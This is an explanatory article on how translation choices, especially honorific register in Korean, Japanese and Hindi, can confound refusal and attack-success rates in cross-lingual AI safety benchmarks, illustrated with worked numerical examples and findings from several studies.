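# Translation validity and native-speaker annotation in cross-lingual AI safety benchmarks, with special attention to honorific languages

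## Honorific languages and translated safety tests

A cross-lingual safety benchmark is a set of test requests that researchers use to compare how a language model behaves in several languages. The requests are risky (such as asking for help with a crime) or socially loaded (such as asking for an opinion about an ethnic group), and they are often written in English and then translated. A translator working into Korean, Japanese or Hindi has to choose grammar that marks the speaker's relationship to the listener, which English does not require. A difference in scores that looks like an effect of language may come from the translator's choice.

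### How a benchmark turns responses into a rate

A researcher sends the model a text request (the prompt), and a human rater or an LLM judge (a second language model) labels the model's response, for example as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. The researcher then compares the share of each label across languages.

Studies in this literature often report an attack success rate and a refusal rate. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts (prompts designed to provoke harmful output) that draw an unsafe response. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. The two need not add up to 100%. For example, a model given 200 adversarial prompts in Korean might refuse 150, give unsafe help on 20 and answer the other 30 harmlessly, such as with general advice or a reply that misses the point. Its attack success rate would be 20/200, or 10%,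 and its refusal rate would be 75%. If its attack success rate on the English originals were 6%, the gap between the languages would be four percentage points.

Attack success rate and refusal rate are each hard to interpret alone. A low attack success rate can reflect caution, or comprehension too weak for the model to produce a harmful answer, which is a real possibility in languages it handles poorly. A high refusal rate is desirable on dangerous prompts but a fault on harmless ones.

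*LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a Korean test of in-car assistants, is a small example of this scoring chain. It defines 13 measures, one of which covers harmful requests. In the printed example for that measure, a driver wants the navigation system's help with abandoning a pet, and the desired response is a refusal. Three LLM judges mark each response yes or no, and the majority decides. To pick the judges, Jeong and colleagues had three annotators independently label each of 803 examples, then kept the models whose labels came closest to the human ones. *LoCar* covers only Korean, but a cross-lingual benchmark repeats much the same procedure for each language.

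### Speech levels and referent honorifics

Register is the level of formality and respect in an utterance. English speakers adjust it with optional words and phrases such as "please", "could you" or "sir". An honorific is a word or grammatical form that marks respect or social distance. In the languages discussed here, honorifics affect verb forms or pronouns.

Korean has two honorific systems that are used together. One is speech levels, sets of verb endings that mark the speaker's relation to the listener. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation*, count six levels, two of which are falling out of use. Some grammars add a seventh, now found mostly in scripture and historical drama. Three levels matter most for chatbot prompts. Hapsyo is formal and polite, and people use it with customers, in work meetings and on the television news.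 Haeyo is polite but less formal, and is the usual choice between adults who are not close. People use hae with close friends and relatives, or when speaking to children. Strangers often begin in hapsyo and shift to haeyo as they talk.

A referent honorific shows respect to the person spoken about, who may or may not be the listener. The most common one in Korean is *-si-*, which a speaker inserts into a verb when its subject deserves respect. A few special verbs show respect to the person who receives an action. Because the speech level depends on the listener and *-si-* depends on the subject, the two combine freely. A pupil who tells a friend that the teacher is coming can use *osyeo*, which has *-si-* for the teacher and a familiar hae ending for the friend. When telling the teacher that a friend is coming, the pupil uses *wayo*, which has a polite ending and no *-si-*.

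Japanese grammars traditionally distinguish polite, respectful and humble language. The polite endings *desu* and *masu* show politeness to the listener. Respectful forms raise the person who acts. According to a university course handout, Ankara Üniversitesi's *対人関係と言語* ("Interpersonal relations and language"), this person can be the listener or a third party. Humble forms lower the speaker or the speaker's own group. The verb "to do" is *suru* among friends, *shimasu* in polite conversation, *nasaru* when a respected person acts, and *itasu* when speakers refer humbly to their own actions. Respectful and humble verbs can also take the polite ending (*nasaimasu*, *itashimasu*) because they concern the person spoken about.

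The official Japanese guideline on honorifics, 文化審議会's *敬語の指針* (2007), divides them into five types instead of the older three. It splits humble language in two and makes a separate type for "beautified" words such as *o-sake*, where the prefix makes the noun more refined (Sugo, 2021). The older scheme is enough for most questions about prompts, but raters who label individual words need to know which scheme applies.

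Hindi marks the distinction in both the word for "you" and the verb. *Tu* is intimate, *tum* familiar and *aap* formal. "Tell" is *bata* with *tu*, *batao* with *tum* and *bataiye* with *aap*, so the verb shows the relationship even when the speaker omits the pronoun. Hindi speakers also use plural forms as a referent honorific for a single respected third person.

Many languages besides these three mark politeness. FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues (2022) checked the 51 language versions of *MASSIVE*, a collection of requests to voice assistants, against a database of the world's grammars. They found 21 with a two-way choice between familiar and formal "you", as in French *tu* and *vous*, eight with more than two levels, and seven in which polite speakers avoid the pronoun altogether. The database had no information on another eleven. In Korean and Japanese, the choice affects an unusually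 large part of the sentence.

### Asking the way to the station

The English request "Tell me the way to the station" is harmless and does not show who is talking to whom. In Korean it begins with *yeogeuro ganeun gireul*, "the way that goes to the station", followed by *allyeo*, from a verb meaning "to let know". It ends with a form of *juda*, "to give", which here adds the sense of doing the speaker a favour and carries all the social information in the sentence.

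| Ending of the request | Speech level | Contains *-si-* | A likely listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| *allyeo jusipsio* | hapsyo | yes | an official at a counter, a customer, a stranger on a formal occasion |
| *allyeo juseyo* | haeyo | yes | a passer-by, a colleague, an older acquaintance |
| *allyeo jwo* | hae | no | a close friend, a younger sibling, a child |

*Allyeo jusipsio* marks formal distance and honours the listener, who is also the subject of the verb. *Allyeo juseyo* honours the listener equally through *-si-* but is less formal, and most people would use it with a stranger in the street. *Allyeo jwo* presupposes closeness or seniority, so it is normal with a friend but rude to an adult stranger.

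A fourth form, *allyeo jwoyo*, takes the polite haeyo ending without *-si-*. Yoon and colleagues include the corresponding form in their examples of customers asking a bank to open an account. "Polite or impolite" is too coarse a description of a Korean prompt, since *juseyo* and *jwoyo* share a speech level but differ in the respect they show to the listener as the person performing the action.

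All of these translate back into English as "Tell me the way to the station", perhaps with a "please". When Jeong and colleagues described their Korean test in English, they left the honorific measures out of their table of examples because the translations did not show the distinction. A Korean prompt can therefore pass back-translation, which checks a translation's meaning by translating it back into the source language, even if its register is quite wrong.

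### What grammar requires and what context decides

A finished Korean sentence needs a verb ending, and that ending belongs to a speech level. 成 (1991) goes further in *국어 敬語法의 일반적 특징*, an essay on the general features of Korean honorifics, claiming that no sentence or expression can stand outside the honorific system, and that none can therefore be separated from the situation in which it is used. In Japanese, a full sentence requires a choice between plain and polite endings. In Hindi, a speaker making a request of one person must choose between *tu*, *tum* and *aap*, even if only through the verb form.

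成's claim holds better for full sentences than for the fragments people also type. Yoon and colleagues include requests with no request ending, in which the customer just names the thing wanted, and Jeong and colleagues added short keyword-style commands to their test for the same reason. A fragment like "way to station" avoids the choice of speech level, but it also changes the prompt from a sentence into something like a search query. A translator who uses fragments to stay neutral therefore introduces another difference from the English.

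Speakers choose among the honorific forms in their language according to the situation. *敬語に関する規範意識の問題点* (野呂), a paper on Japanese students' ideas of correct honorifics, lists relative rank, closeness, membership of the same group, the formality of the occasion and the topic as factors a speaker has to weigh in an instant. Group membership can override rank. A Japanese employee uses respectful verbs for the company president inside the office but humble verbs for the president when talking to a client, because the president counts as part of the employee's own group when the listener is an outsider.

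Native speakers are not always sure how to address someone politely. 김, in *일반 사회(공공장소)에서의 언어 예절*, an article on polite language in public places, describes how Koreans hesitate over what to call a shop assistant or how to excuse themselves to someone they meet in the street. A chatbot is even harder to address because it has no age, rank or family tie to the user. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that the requests in their collection are addressed to a device, and they see the collection as a chance to learn how people adapt politeness to one. A person might reasonably use *allyeo jwo* to a car navigation system and *allyeo juseyo* to a customer-service bot. The English source text usually does not show which kind of system a translator should have in mind.

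### Three ways to make a multilingual prompt

Direct translation puts a prompt into another language but keeps its original scenario. For example, if an English prompt describes an American tenant who wants the landlord to return a deposit of one month's rent, a direct Korean translation keeps the American tenant, the small deposit and the American court. Every Korean prompt has an English counterpart, so researchers can compare the responses prompt by prompt. However, few Korean users would ever type such a prompt.

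Cultural adaptation, also called transcreation, rewrites the prompt so that its people, institutions and norms belong to the target country. The adapted tenant might have a *jeonse* lease, under which Korean tenants hand over a large lump sum instead of paying monthly rent. This makes the scenario familiar to Korean readers, but more money is at stake and the law is different, so the original and adapted prompts may no longer be equally difficult or sensitive. *MASSIVE* broadly takes this approach. FitzGerald and colleagues hired professional translators to localise an English collection into 50 languages.

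The remaining option is to write prompts directly in the target language, with no English original. Yoon and colleagues did something close to this for banking requests, deriving their patterns from a corpus of 126,598 Korean app reviews. Such prompts can reflect what local users want and how they phrase it, but they have no one-to-one counterparts in another language, so researchers can only compare overall rates on topics that seem equivalent. Prompts that originate in the target language may also be machine-generated. Jeong and colleagues had a language model generate their Korean questions from car manuals and other sources, and people verified part of the labelling. Under any of these methods, a person or a model still has to choose the register of each prompt.

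### What a translated prompt has to preserve

A good translation of a test prompt has the same meaning as the original, uses wording natural to a native speaker, and sets up the same social relation between speaker and listener. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) makes similar distinctions for translation between Japanese and English. Its LLM judge compares two translations on eight dimensions, including accuracy, naturalness, and tone or register.

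A translation can fail in meaning, naturalness or politeness while getting the other two right. A Korean version that asks which station is nearest may be natural and suitably polite, but it changes the meaning of the request. Translating "tell" with the verb for "say" (*malhae juseyo*) keeps the meaning and the politeness but sounds slightly off. *Allyeo jwo* is accurate and idiomatic, but it implies the wrong relationship when addressed to a stranger. A bilingual checker who looks only for errors of meaning will catch the first problem but may well miss the other two.

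Keeping the social relation the same in translation is difficult because the English sentence often doesn't specify one. Someone has to decide that the user is, for example, an adult writing politely to an unfamiliar service, and state this in the instructions to translators. Otherwise each translator has to guess, and the prompts in one language may end up in several registers.

A confound is something that changes along with the factor under study and could itself produce the result. If a team compared neutral English prompts with Korean prompts in a familiar register, register would be a confound. A manipulation check tests whether the stimuli differ in the intended way and in no other relevant way. Here, the team could show the Korean prompts to readers who have not seen the English and ask them who seems to be talking to whom. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent raters give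 the same label, usually corrected for agreement by chance.

Researchers often report agreement between annotators as kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Jeong and colleagues describe their human annotators' agreement as moderate to substantial, with a kappa of 0.4 or more on most measures. The annotators agreed less on conciseness, on whether the assistant asked for clarification when it should have, and on how it handled a user's doubts about an earlier answer, which all depend more on personal judgment.

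## How a translation choice can look like an effect of language

A model's response to a translated prompt may depend on what the prompt asks for, its language, its register, how natural its wording is, and its cultural setting. A researcher who compares English with Korean usually wants to change only the language, but translation tends to change some of the others too. The researcher then cannot tell from the scores alone which change produced a difference.

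Register distorts a comparison only if it differs between the two sets of prompts and also affects the model's responses. Benchmark developers can control whether it differs, since that depends on the translators, but whether it affects responses is an empirical question.

### Changing one thing and implying another

Political scientists have studied a similar problem. In one survey experiment, respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, described as either "a democracy" or "not a democracy", and then said whether they would support a preventive attack. The researchers wanted to know how democracy affects support for war, but people who read "a democracy" are also more likely to picture a country in Europe. Their answers could change because they think the country is democratic or because they think it is European. Assigning the two texts at random does not separate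 these effects, because the word itself prompts both beliefs.

*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) defines the condition that such experiments need. Two versions of a text are information equivalent if every respondent would hold the same beliefs about background features of the scenario after reading either one. If they are not, the measured difference may be unrelated to the effect under study, or even have the wrong sign. Dafoe and colleagues found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed.

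In a cross-lingual benchmark, *Z* is the language version, and the background features include who the user seems to be. *Allyeo jwo* narrows down who that might be, unlike "tell me the way". If requests in hae and in hapsyo came from different people and occasions in a language model's training text, and its responses vary accordingly, this difference matters whether or not the model has beliefs.

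Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask about features that should be the same in both versions. For a benchmark, this would be a manipulation check with native readers of each language. If Korean readers imagine a teenager and Japanese readers imagine an office worker, the prompts differ in more than language.

In the survey experiments, asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract was ineffective. Stating background details evened out their beliefs about those details and closely related ones, but not about other details. A benchmark could similarly state in each prompt that the user is an adult customer writing to an unfamiliar service. This would settle the choice of register in most cases, but it would lengthen every prompt and leave the user's mood and motives unspecified.

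### What a translator can change

Translators who have no instructions about register fall back on a default. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries tested two models in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts. Their printed rules told translators to leave ciphers, computer code, names and numerals unchanged, and to keep technical terms in English unless they were sure of the official equivalent, but none of the rules covered register. Under such rules a Korean translator might put everything in haeyo, while a Japanese colleague uses plain forms because the prompts read like chat messages. A default can also erase the register of the English original. One sample prompt is in the voice of an impatient, slangy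 DJ, and courteous endings would change that character.

Directness can change even when the register stays the same. *Allyeo juseyo* ("tell me") and *allyeo jusil su isseoyo?* ("could you tell me?") are both in haeyo and both contain *-si-*, but the first is a request and the second is, on its face, a question about ability. Languages also differ in how much directness people expect. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, point out that an American-style direct request can sound abrupt in a literal Japanese translation. A literal translation of a blunt English prompt may therefore make the user sound ruder than in the original. In the other direction, an English reader may miss the disagreement in a literal translation of an indirect Japanese reply.

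The severity of a single word can also matter. In one English prompt from the joint exercise, the user wanted the model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used the more neutral *menyalin* ("copy"), and Vij and colleagues report that this affected the response. Replacing *humchida* ("steal") with *gajyeogada* ("take away") would be a similar slip in Korean. The Singapore team, which handled Malay, suggested agreeing on a list of verbs and nouns in advance so that their connotations match across languages.

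Unnatural phrasing can push a score in either direction, because a model that misreads a prompt may fail to give harmful help or may refuse for an irrelevant reason. Another Malay prompt in the exercise asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the prompt's own translation had changed the word to "Helo". The model refused because "Helo" is not an English word, a reason unrelated to safety. A Telugu prompt, translated from Japanese by way of English, asked for personal details about a pupil at a Japanese school. One model garbled the school's name and then declined on privacy grounds, so its response looked safe although it had misunderstood whom the question was about.

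Register mixing often arises when a person or system translates sentences one at a time. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, trained an English–Russian system that saw only single sentences, and had people check its translations of 2,000 pairs of consecutive film subtitles. In 140 pairs, each sentence was good alone but the two did not fit together. Words that depend on the speech situation, such as "you", caused 37% of these mismatches, and 67% of those, or about a quarter of the 140 pairs, were clashes between formal and informal "you". In one such pair, a character says *vy* (formal "you") and then gives an order with the familiar verb form *skazhi*.

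The rate is probably conservative, since the annotators rejected a pair only if no further context could make it acceptable. But the system is old, and a modern model that translates a whole prompt at once should be less likely to make this mistake, though translation systems still make others. The risk is greatest for prompts with several sentences of story before the request.

Differences between languages can also arise when annotators judge the model's responses. Vij and colleagues describe English and French responses with similar content. The French annotator judged the details specific enough to act on, but the English annotator did not. Even perfect translations would not remove that kind of gap.

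### A ten-point gap without an effect of language

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model refuses 70% of polite prompts and 50% of plain prompts, in both Korean and Japanese. A team translates the same 100 English requests into each language. Because the translators have different habits, 80 of the Korean prompts are polite, but only 30 of the Japanese prompts are.

In both languages, the model refuses 70% of polite prompts and 50% of plain ones. The Korean set has 80 polite prompts and 20 plain ones, so the model refuses 56 and 10, or 66 in total. The Japanese set has 30 polite prompts and 70 plain ones, so it refuses 21 and 35, or 56 in total. The benchmark therefore reports a ten-point gap between the languages that comes entirely from the different mix of polite and plain prompts.

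| Polite prompts in each set | Korean refusal rate | Japanese refusal rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% Korean, 30% Japanese | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| 50% in both | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 80% in both | 66% | 66% | 0 |

If *p* is the share of polite prompts, the refusal rate in percent is 50 + 20*p*. The gap is therefore 20 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 10 points, and it would be zero if both languages had the same share of polite prompts. A larger benchmark would not help. With 1,000 prompts in each language, the standard error of the gap would be about two percentage points, so the team would find a highly significant difference and still wrongly attribute it to language.

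Unequal shares of polite prompts can also hide a real effect. Suppose the model refuses 60% of polite and 40% of plain prompts in Korean, while the Japanese figures stay the same. If 80% of the Korean prompts are polite, the overall Korean refusal rate is 48 + 8 = 56%, the same as the Japanese rate. The benchmark would show no difference, even though the model refuses ten points less often in Korean in both registers.

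Equalising the share of polite prompts gives a single answer only if register has the same effect in both languages. Suppose again that the model refuses 70% of polite Korean prompts and 50% of plain ones, but that it refuses 60% of Japanese prompts whatever their register. If half the prompts in each set are polite, the refusal rate is 60% in both languages. If 80% are polite, the Korean rate is six points higher than the Japanese rate, and if 20% are polite, it is six points lower. No single figure describes the difference between the languages, so the researchers should report the rates for polite and plain prompts separately.

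A team can reweight its results by register if every prompt's register has been labelled. This works less well if translators tended to use polite forms for some topics and plain forms for others, because the difference between polite and plain prompts would then partly be a difference in topic. Translating every request into both registers avoids this problem because each request serves as its own control, but it doubles the number of prompts.

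### Why back-translation misses the difference

Tyupa (2011), in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool*, describes back-translation as a widely used check on research instruments in fields such as cross-cultural psychology, educational assessment and nursing. A second translator puts the translation back into the source language, and someone compares the result with the original. Because both texts in this comparison are in the source language, nobody assesses the translation in its own language. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, identify this as the main weakness of the method when researchers use it alone.

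Back-translation into English unavoidably loses register. All four Korean versions of the station request can come back as "tell me", and however skilled the back-translator is, a reader of the English can't tell which version was used. In the invented example, the Korean and Japanese sets could both pass without correction, because a set that is 80% polite and one that is 30% polite look the same in English. Unnatural phrasing is also lost when the back-translator turns an awkward Korean sentence into fluent English.

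There is evidence that back-translation misses problems in practice. Behr's *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017) examined the back-translation records of a large European quality-of-life survey. When additional people compared the original with the back-translation again, they did not consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers who checked the translations directly found many problems that back-translation had missed, and some of its warnings were false alarms.

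Back-translation can miss a real error or suggest one that isn't there, and Behr and Hanke give an example of each. A German version of "I have felt downhearted and depressed" used *depressiv*, which leans towards the clinical condition, but the back-translation, "low and depressed", looked fine. A questionnaire item about the social activities of a club, society or association was translated soundly, but the back-translation, "an association, a collective or a federation", looks like an error. Back-translation can still catch a plain mistake of meaning, such as a German version that turned charity "campaigning" into election campaigning.

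These findings concern survey questionnaires, not prompts for language models, and Behr and Hanke say that experimental evidence on which translation method gives better data is scarce. The argument about register does not depend on such evidence, because it follows from several Korean forms sharing one English translation. It would help if the back-translator added notes such as "formal, to a stranger", but that would mean judging the Korean directly, which a native speaker could do without translating it back into English. Statistical screening can also find suspect prompts, and *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) estimates a separate cross-lingual gap for each prompt.

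### When one ending carries two features

A researcher measuring the effect of politeness might compare *allyeo juseyo* with *allyeo jwo*. These differ in both speech level and the honorific marker *-si-*, so if the model responds differently, either feature could be the reason.

| | Without *-si-* | With *-si-* |
|---|---|---|
| hae | *jwo* | (*jusyeo*) |
| haeyo | *jwoyo* | *juseyo* |

Including *jwoyo* separates the effect of speech level from that of the honorific *-si-*, because *jwoyo* differs from *jwo* only in speech level and from *juseyo* only in lacking *-si-*. If, hypothetically, a model refuses 50% of requests with *jwo*, 52% with *jwoyo* and 60% with *juseyo*, then two of the ten percentage points come from the speech level and eight from the honorific. A researcher who compared only *jwo* and *juseyo* would have attributed all ten to "politeness".

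The remaining form, *jusyeo*, is in brackets because it is odd as a request, where it would honour the listener but address them familiarly. It is normal in a statement to a friend about what a respected person does. Without a natural request using *jusyeo*, a researcher cannot test whether *-si-* has a different effect in hae than in haeyo. *Jusipsio* and *juseyo* both contain *-si-*, so the researcher can still use them to compare hapsyo with haeyo.

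*Jwoyo* isolates the speech level only grammatically. To a stranger it can sound a little less considerate than *juseyo*, and readers may picture a different kind of speaker. This is the problem of information equivalence again, and a reason to ask native readers about each form even when the grammatical contrast is clean.

In Japanese, too, a change of register can affect the content. *Pragmatic constraints on subject-oriented honorifics in Yaeyaman and Japanese* (Davis, 2020) defines honorific variants as sentences that share the same main content and differ only in honorific content. This is also a good standard for test prompts, but some verbs make it hard to meet. The respectful verb *irassharu* replaces the ordinary verbs for being somewhere, going and coming, so the respectful version of a sentence that clearly said Suzuki was going to the sea could also mean that Suzuki was already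 there.

### Mixed registers in grammar and conversation

Linguists disagree about why mixed honorifics often sound wrong. Mohammadi (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?*, outlines two approaches. In the syntactic approach, an abstract honorific feature near the edge of the clause governs all the second-person forms in it, so a clash is a failure of grammatical agreement. In the other approach, individual words carry the honorific meaning, so a clash sounds strange because the speaker expresses incompatible attitudes by honouring the listener with one word and withholding that honour with another.

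Agreement rules also differ between languages. In Croatian, everything that agrees with a polite plural "you" is plural. In French, the verb is plural but an adjective describing one person stays singular, as in *vous êtes content*. The French sentence is correct, so a checker cannot apply one language's consistency rule to another.

Mohammadi gives an example from colloquial Farsi. A speaker who asks her grandmother whether she has had her tea can use the polite plural pronoun *šoma* with a singular possessive and a singular verb, which conveys both respect and closeness. This mixture has its own rules, since it would be inappropriate with a manager and doesn't work if the verb is singular but the possessive stays plural. When Mohammadi gave similar family scenes to four native speakers, they mostly produced this mixed pattern, though four people are too few to show how common it is.

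Some combinations only look mixed, as with *osyeo* when a pupil says it to a friend about a teacher. A rater has to know who the listener and the subject of the verb are before labeling a sentence's register inconsistent.

Native speakers may also disagree. Davis asked Japanese speakers about a sentence in which a high-ranking person and a low-ranking person go to the sea together. Some accepted only the plain verb, some preferred the respectful one, and a third group rejected both and rephrased the sentence. Davis attributes the split to differences in how speakers rank two rules that conflict here, one against showing too little honour and the other against showing too much. His survey of Japanese speakers was informal, but he found the same division between varieties of Yaeyaman, a language of Japan's far southern islands. If raters disagree over such a sentence, it does not necessarily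 mean that one of them was careless.

Korean speakers ordinarily shift between speech levels from one sentence to the next. According to *Korean honorific speech style shift*, a study of Korean sentence endings, native speakers frequently alternate between honorific levels even within one turn of talk, with no change in the outward situation. In *Revisiting "polite" –yo and "deferential" –supnita speech style shifting in Korean*, Brown (2015) analysed a talk show in which speakers moved between haeyo endings and *-supnita*, the hapsyo ending for statements. He concluded that *-supnita* marks a formal, presentational stance. A speaker might use it to introduce a topic, then return to haeyo to chat about it.

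A Korean prompt that mixes haeyo and hapsyo may be natural, but one that switches from hapsyo to hae while addressing the same stranger, for no apparent reason, probably is not. Even natural mixing can confound a benchmark if it is common in one language's prompts and rare in another's. The labels should therefore record separately whether a prompt mixes registers and whether the mixing is a mistake.

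### Two meanings of equivalence

Two prompts can be equivalent because they use the same grammatical form, or because each uses the form a native speaker would choose in that situation, and these standards often conflict. Many Japanese teenagers use plain forms when asking a parent for money, whereas many Hindi speakers call their parents *aap*, the polite "you". A translator must either match the grammar and make one of these teenagers sound odd, or match the situation and give them different levels of formality.

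A checker can verify formal equivalence from the text alone. It is most useful within one language, where a researcher can keep the request fixed and change an ending. It is less useful between languages because their honorific systems do not match one to one. For example, Korean *hapsyo* and *haeyo* would both usually become *desu* and *masu* in Japanese and *aap* in Hindi.

Tenzer and colleagues favour the situational standard, which they call functional equivalence: a translation should have the intended social effect in the target culture. This standard suits a test of how a model treats ordinary users, but someone must specify the situation and find out what native speakers would write in it. Speakers may disagree, especially about how to address a chatbot. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each language and culture, but warn that equivalence is hard to achieve even if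 a team rewrites every prompt from scratch.

The better standard depends on what the researchers want to know. If 80% of Korean users and 30% of Japanese users wrote politely, the 66% and 56% in the invented example would fairly represent how often users of each language meet a refusal, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the model treats Korean itself more cautiously. If the 80% and 30% reflected only the translators' habits, the refusal rates would measure neither the users' experience nor the effect of the language. When a benchmark includes every request in both registers, researchers can compare the languages within each register. They can also estimate how often users meet a refusal by weighting each register's rate by its share in a sample of real users' messages.

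## What translation systems do to honorifics and harmful requests

Translation software, like a human translator without instructions, uses a default register. When a benchmark team uses it to produce all of a dataset's prompts in one language, that default can affect every prompt. A language model used as a translator can also refuse to translate a harmful request or tone it down.

### Korean politeness with and without a known listener

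An English sentence often doesn't show which Korean ending its translation needs. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) describes an early English–Korean system that let users choose a politeness mode. Its developers added a marker to every English training sentence to show how polite the Korean counterpart was. In a test of only 50 sentences, the system produced the right mode 70 to 80% of the time. The meaning stayed exactly the same across modes for 43 sentences but changed for the other seven. That system is old, but anyone who automatically generates polite and plain versions of a prompt still needs to check that the meaning stays the same.

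*Investigating the Automatic Translation of Korean Honorifics* (Cihlar, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compared more recent systems. Some were sequence-to-sequence models, which convert an input text directly into an output text. Others were language models, either general ones trained to follow instructions or ones trained further for translation. Each system translated once with only the sentence (the implicit condition) and once with added information about the addressee (the explicit condition).

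The translation-trained language models used polite forms more often than the instruction-following ones in both conditions, and they used them more often than humans preferred. Two teams could therefore translate the same English prompts with different kinds of language model and end up with Korean prompts in different registers.

Naming the addressee made translations from the sequence-to-sequence models more polite and those from both kinds of language model more casual. A more casual translation isn't necessarily worse, but a team that describes the listener in its instructions should check the output, because the effect can differ between systems.

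Models lean towards particular forms in Javanese, a language of Indonesia, as they do in Korean. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (2025) reports that models struggle with most Javanese honorific levels and favour certain ones.

### English emails in Japanese

Tenzer and colleagues tested how much a translation changes when the prompt identifies the reader. American employees of a technology company wrote five fictional emails from a subordinate to a supervisor: a request for more time, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a message of thanks. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese under three prompts, producing 15 translations. One prompt asked only for a translation. Another said that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite, natural tone. The longest prompt added rules of Japanese business etiquette.

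A native speaker of Japanese, trained by the lead author, labelled the translations with a published coding scheme for speech acts such as requests and apologies. These are some of the counts:

| Feature | English originals | Translation only | Reader described | Etiquette rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Wording centred on the speaker ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
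| Intensifiers | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Apology before the main point | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4.5 dropped "I", as Japanese normally does, but kept the American first names and added a polite suffix (*-san* or *-sama*). It switched to surnames when the prompt described the reader. First names reappeared with the longest prompt because it asked for full names in the signature.

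Tenzer and colleagues had expected the more detailed prompts to produce more indirect Japanese, but directness shifted only slightly and inconsistently. Each condition had only four to six labelled cases, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only one person labelled the Japanese texts, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators for them.

The extra politeness sometimes changed the content. In the request for more time, the American writer blamed a dashboard that nobody had updated. The version with etiquette rules added *watashi no kakunin-busoku*, "my failure to check properly", so the sender admitted a fault. This may be good business Japanese, but it would change the meaning of a benchmark prompt. A team that asks for culturally suitable prompts should say whether the translator may add apologies, reasons or admissions.

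Fifty native speakers then rated, on a seven-point scale, how appropriate the emails were. The average was 5.52 for the simplest prompt, 5.72 with the reader described and 5.83 with the etiquette rules. Both longer prompts scored reliably higher than the simplest one, but the difference between those two could easily have been chance. Most of the gain came from a short description of the reader, and raters found even the simplest prompt's emails fairly acceptable.

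Smaller models may benefit less from such instructions. Fong and Hayashi, in *Prompt-Based Interventions and Evaluation Challenges in Culturally Aware Dialogue Translation*, used Llama-3.1-8B to translate casual and business dialogues between English and Japanese. Stating the formality or the target culture in the prompt helped in some cases but not others, and the proportions of different error types hardly changed. "Unnatural style", a category that included poor honorific choices, made up 46% of the errors in translations into Japanese, compared with 26% in translations into English. For English-to-Japanese business dialogues, the share of usable outputs fell from 92% with the basic prompt to 72% with the fullest one.

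Fong and Hayashi also found that COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, could score a better-sounding translation below a worse one. Their paper was not peer reviewed, and they recommend using several annotators in future work. Still, a team that selects its translator by COMET score alone could choose one that handles register badly.

### Respect for the person a prompt mentions

A translator into Hindi also has to decide how much respect to show a third person. "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* with a referent honorific and *vah chikitsak hai* without one. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice in Hindi and in Bengali, which makes a similar distinction, using about 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language. The articles were mostly about people, but some were about gods, animals or fictional characters. Honorific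 forms appeared in 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones.

They then tested six models on two tasks. In free generation, a model received a description of someone's fame, age, gender and other attributes, and wrote a paragraph directly in Hindi or Bengali. In translation, it wrote the paragraph in English and then translated its own text. (The abstract mentions 1,000 entities, but the methods section gives 10,000 per language.) The table shows how often, in percent, the models used honorifics when the prompt included the person's name.

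| Model | Hindi, generated | Hindi, translated | Bengali, generated | Bengali, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 56.1 | 85.3 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 99.6 | 49.8 |
| Gemma | 72.9 | 49.9 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 28.8 | 75.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 92.9 | 64.0 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Krutrim-2 | 70.6 | 35.1 | 97.3 | 53.3 |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, a model used fewer honorifics when translating than when writing freely, and every translation figure was below the Wikipedia rate for that language. English has no corresponding grammatical form, so the models may have defaulted to the plain one, though the study doesn't establish the cause. A model's free writing in Hindi is therefore a poor guide to the register of its translations. The results also differ from the excess politeness in Korean, which involved addressing a listener rather than referring to someone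 else.

When the prompts did not name a real person, the share of honorifics in translation rose in 11 of the 12 cases. Mistral's Hindi share, for example, rose from 28.8% to 67.9%.

Gender affected honorific use, but differently in Wikipedia and in the models. Hindi Wikipedia used honorifics in about 82% of its articles on men and 68% of those on women, while the Bengali figures were 88% and 85%. In free generation with names, GPT-4o, Llama and Krutrim favoured honorifics more for women than for men in both languages, while Gemma, Mistral and Qwen did the reverse. These results come from free generation, so they don't show which way the same models would lean when translating a prompt about a woman.

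GPT-4o labelled the honorifics. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, its labels agreed well with those of native speakers in Hindi (kappa 0.78) but only moderately in Bengali (0.47), so the Bengali percentages are less certain. Native speakers agreed with each other almost perfectly about which form a Hindi article used (0.97), but less about which form they would choose themselves (0.75). Automatic labelling may also be difficult in Korean, where Jeong and colleagues found that LLM judges confused haeyo with hapsyo.

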